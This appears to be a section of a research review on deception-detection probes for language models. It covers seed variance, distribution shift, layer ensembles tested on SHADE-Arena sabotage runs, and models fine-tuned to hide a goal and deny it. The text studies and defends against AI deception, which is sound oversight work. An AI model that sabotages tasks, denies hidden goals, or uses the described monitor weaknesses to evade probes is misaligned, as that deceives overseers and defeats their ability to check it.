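Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is positive when the reply is a lie and negative when it is honest. The second is positive when the prompt asks for a lie and negative when it asks for honesty. In all the training and test data, the model does as the prompt asks, and every activation has the form (t, t). Probe A is (1, 0) and probe B is (0, 1). They are perpendicular, but both give every reply a score of t, so testing on this data can't distinguish them.

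| Reply | Activation | Probe A | Probe B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, as the prompt asked | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, as the prompt asked | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lie, though the prompt asked for honesty | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Honest, though the prompt asked for a lie | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Probe A is right on the last two kinds of reply, and probe B is wrong. Without a penalty, different starting weights could produce either probe, just as they led to different points in the flat valley. With a penalty, training would return a multiple of (1, 1) every time, so the direction would agree across seeds, but the probe couldn't classify either of those two kinds of reply. A single labelled example of either one would help, but more data like the original wouldn't.

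Natarajan and colleagues describe a real case much like the last row. The system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The probe trained with the standard pair of prompts, one honest and one deceptive, flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying.

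One hand-picked example can't establish that explanation, but the standard probe did badly on the whole dataset the example illustrates. In that dataset, prompts pressure the model into contradicting facts it knows. The probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best of the specialised probes reached 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some direction therefore separated the classes almost perfectly in nearly every dataset, though not necessarily by detecting deception. The difficulty is finding a good direction before examples of the new kind of deception exist.

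### What the 2,000 deception probes varied

Natarajan and colleagues' finding that prompts explained about 71% of the variance in performance is easy to mistake for a result about seeds. They trained their 2,000 probes with different combinations of four choices:

- the pair of system prompts;
- the set of factual statements used as the model's replies, with about 200 statements in each set;
- the layer, which was 20, 25 or 31 in Gemma 2 9B;
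- the rule for choosing tokens, such as the first five tokens of the reply or all but the last five.

An analysis of variance then compares the average AUROC for each option and computes how much of the total variance each choice accounts for.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |
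| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The seed was not one of the choices. Repeating a run with another seed keeps the method fixed and measures how much the result varies by chance. Changing the prompts changes which contrast the probe learns, much as Braun's seven prompt formats each gave a different steering vector. The 71% therefore mostly reflects the choice of target, and training with more seeds on the same prompts would not reduce it.

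The results still give indirect evidence about sampling. Switching to another set of statements replaces every reply the probe learns from, yet it had little effect on average AUROC. Redrawing statements of the same kind would therefore probably have little effect on average too. Any effect that depends on the prompts would be included in the unexplained part.

Each choice's share depends on how widely it was varied. All three layers came from the middle of Gemma or later, and none was close to the end. Judging by the next study, including the first and last layers would probably have increased the layer's share.

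### Seeds differ more when the inputs shift

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbeDrift, a set of tests for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The tests keep the amount of training data fixed but make the data less and less like the test data. The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a probe's ranking of answers picks out the ones to reject. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

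Stacey and colleagues used one seed for most of their results, but they also trained probes with five seeds on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five seeds.

| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
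| Datasets for a different task | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

Different seeds gave nearly the same results on familiar questions but differed much more after a large shift. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the increase from 0.07 to 0.10 could be chance, but the increase from 0.03 to 0.10 probably isn't. Averaging the middle-layer results over three test datasets reduced the standard deviations to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, because a seed's high and low results on different datasets partly cancel.

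Results from one seed can be very misleading. The single run in the main results scored −0.33 for the last layer after the largest shift, which suggests that the probe is systematically backwards, but the mean across seeds was −0.02, which suggests that it has stopped working.

These probes are small neural networks with several layers, so their spread doesn't measure how much linear directions vary. Stacey and colleagues also compared two ways of training linear probes, averaging over two language models and three datasets. Linear regression fitted by gradient descent scored 0.52 on familiar data and 0.26 on a different task, while solving the same regression exactly gave 0.39 and 0.05. With only 1,800 examples to fit several thousand weights, the fitting method affected scores even on familiar data, and affected them more on the different task.

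More training data of the same kind didn't reliably improve scores on a different task. For the middle-layer network on Llama, doubling the training set lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.17, and quadrupling it gave 0.32. Differences between random seeds may explain much of this variation. Still, if the low scores were mainly due to estimation noise, four times the data should have raised them noticeably.

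### An ensemble across layers

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes on a much larger dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). It has 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, and each conversation is labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. One of their four detectors is an ensemble of six linear probes, each for a different layer between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The ensemble doesn't combine seeds, because every probe uses seed 0 for its starting weights and data order.

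To score an action, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question about it, such as whether the model did anything the user had not asked for. They run each linear probe on the answers "No" and "Yes", convert both scores to probabilities and take the difference. The ensemble's score is the average difference across layers. Because the scores are converted to probabilities before they are averaged, a single direction generally can't reproduce the ensemble's score, as it could if the raw linear scores were averaged.

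The main test used SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and, in half the runs, also has instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The table compares the linear ensemble with three other detectors for the two agents where the contrast is sharpest. One of the three replaces each linear probe in the ensemble with a small neural network. The axial probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers together, and the covariance probe uses the mean and covariance of activations over several tokens. "Held-out" is AUROC on FIBS conversations kept out of training, from the runs used to compare training settings. "Sabotage" is the share of steps after the side task began that the detector flagged, with a threshold that falsely flags 1% of other steps.

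| Detector | Kimi K3: held-out | Kimi K3: sabotage | Nemotron-3 Ultra: held-out | Nemotron-3 Ultra: sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 0.923 | 16.4% | 0.969 | 45.6% |
| Neural-network ensemble | 0.917 | 30.5% | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| Axial probe | 0.999 | 61.2% | 0.999 | 29.9% |
| Covariance probe | 0.999 | 64.5% | 0.998 | 29.1% |

The linear ensemble was the best detector for Nemotron-3 Ultra and by far the worst for Kimi K3. On Nemotron, the detectors' ranking on sabotage was almost the reverse of their ranking on held-out conversations. The held-out figures for the two ensembles are averages over separate layers, so combining the layers may give higher figures. A developer who chose by held-out AUROC would have picked the axial probe for both agents, which would have been a good choice for Kimi K3 but a poor one for Nemotron.

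AUROC understates the gap between the detectors on sabotage. On Kimi K3, it was 0.89 for the linear ensemble and 0.98 for the axial and covariance probes, but at a 1% false-alarm rate those probes caught almost four times as many steps as the ensemble. Because this compares different kinds of detector, it doesn't show how much averaging over layers contributed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether their probes pick up information that isn't in the text. They used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Each model falsely denied its own goal and truthfully denied goals it didn't have. The axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the models and 0.63 for the worst. In one case, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, and the probe separated them with an AUROC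 of 0.995.

This is better evidence than text classification provides that a detector measures something about the model's own state. But the probabilities the models assigned to admitting or denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The axial probe is also not a single direction, and detecting a state doesn't show that the model uses the detected pattern to produce its answer.

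### When there are only a few examples

A developer may have thousands of honest replies and only a handful of confirmed deceptive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negative examples help. They compared probes trained with the extra negatives to probes trained on equal numbers of each class, over ten seeds that reshuffled the training and test examples. The tasks were to recognise spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations, with 1,750 negative examples, and to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340.

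For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty when there were one to ten positive examples. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

A difference of means shows why such gains are limited. If each coordinate has variance σ² within a class, the estimate's variance per coordinate is σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, that is 0.4σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2σ², the same as having ten of each. The remaining variance comes almost entirely from the five positives, so adding more negatives can't remove it. A logistic probe may gain somewhat more, because the negatives also improve its estimate of how activations vary within a class.

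The benefit did not clearly carry over to new inputs. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with one to ten positives, but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives lowered both measures.

These results are also averages over ten draws of the examples. A developer with three confirmed cases of deception has only one draw, and all three might come from the same unusual setting. Having a language model write more positives doesn't solve this. Doubling the positives with synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but adding much more synthetic spam made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the synthetic emails.

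### Is one direction enough?

The case for relying on one direction is that an overseer needs reliable scores, and a unique vector is neither necessary nor sufficient for those. If several directions rank replies in nearly the same order, an overseer can use any of them, so the low cosines between Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes are not in themselves a reason to distrust one of those probes. Simple probes can also compete with monitors that need far more compute. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear ensemble caught 45.6% of the sabotage steps at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the same model reading its own transcripts caught 22.4%.

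The scores are known to agree only on inputs someone has tested, and equally good directions can diverge on untested ones. Oversight depends heavily on untested inputs, because the behaviour a developer most wants to catch may be one nobody has seen. The spread across Stacey and colleagues' seeds grew from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.10 under the largest distribution shift, though their networks were small.

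Both arguments seem right, but about different claims. One well-tested direction can support the claim about tested inputs, even if other runs don't reproduce the vector. The reply is stronger for new inputs, but it understates the problem. Between familiar questions and a different task, the mean score of the middle-layer probes fell by 0.33, about three times the standard deviation across seeds after the shift. Most of that loss was common to the runs, so a developer who looked only at the spread across seeds would notice a problem but badly underestimate its size.

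### A checking procedure

Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole. Researchers have tried some of the steps, and others are inferences from the results above.

One way to test a direction is to retrain with different starting weights, data order or examples, changing one at a time and using separate sets of examples where possible. Researchers have done this for several kinds of direction and found instability. Separate sets are impossible with only a few positive examples. Retraining with one positive left out each time would at least show whether the probe depends on a single case, though this is an inference.

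Comparing single runs can be misleading even with large datasets. When Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set for Kimi K3 from 39,000 conversations to about 153,000, the neural-network ensemble's AUROC on sabotage rose by 0.175. No other detector gained more than 0.026 on any of the three agents they tested this way. With one run at each size, it's hard to tell whether the extra data helped or the smaller run was unlucky.

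**2. Spread between runs.** Before averaging, it helps to compare the runs' scores on individual inputs as well as their average performance, and to look for separate groups. In a related check, Natarajan and colleagues used a split-half test to examine the choice between specialised probes. The rank correlation between halves averaged 0.69, but ranged from 0.99 on one dataset to 0.20 on another where all the probes did poorly. A ranking that changes between halves is a poor basis for choosing one probe. The idea that the spread between seeds can show how far to trust a probe on new inputs is still an inference.

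**3. Testing under shift.** This step has the most direct support. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing on both small and large shifts, because methods that work under small shifts often fail under large ones. The tests should also include cases that separate the behaviour from whatever usually accompanies it. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data included replies that agree with a user who is right. These made up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, and a probe that had learned only to recognise agreement would misclassify them.

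If the developer knows which kind of deception to expect, a specialised probe may help. Natarajan and colleagues generated test data for each of their 16 types of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12. However, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only eight types, so a probe's label is an unreliable guide to what it detects best.

**4. Causal effect needs a separate test.** This test is necessary for the claim about representation and for anyone who intends to steer with the direction. It involves adding or removing the direction, measuring what the model does, and comparing the result with that of random directions that have equal side effects. Researchers have run such tests many times and often found that the best probe is not the best steering direction. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection,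 so a failed test at the probe's own layer isn't conclusive. Even a direction that fails at every layer may still detect the concept well.

**5. Disagreement between probes can serve as a warning.** An overseer can keep several probes and send inputs on which they disagree to a person or another kind of monitor. The extra probes take little compute, but the thresholds need adjusting. If five probes each raise false alarms on 1% of honest replies, flagging a reply whenever any of them does could raise false alarms on up to 5%. For deception probes that differ only in their seed, the usefulness of this step is inferred rather than tested.

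Stacey and colleagues tested a related warning, the distance of an input's activation from the training data. For the most familiar inputs, their method gives equal weight to the probe and to the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The probe's weight falls with distance and reaches zero for inputs further away than about half of the training examples. With short answers from Llama, this raised the score from 0.46 to 0.61 on the smallest shift. On the larger shifts the method scored 0.57, against 0.26 to 0.35 for the probe, because it relied almost entirely on the model's own probabilities. With long answers those probabilities were no better than chance, and the method scored close to zero on every shift.
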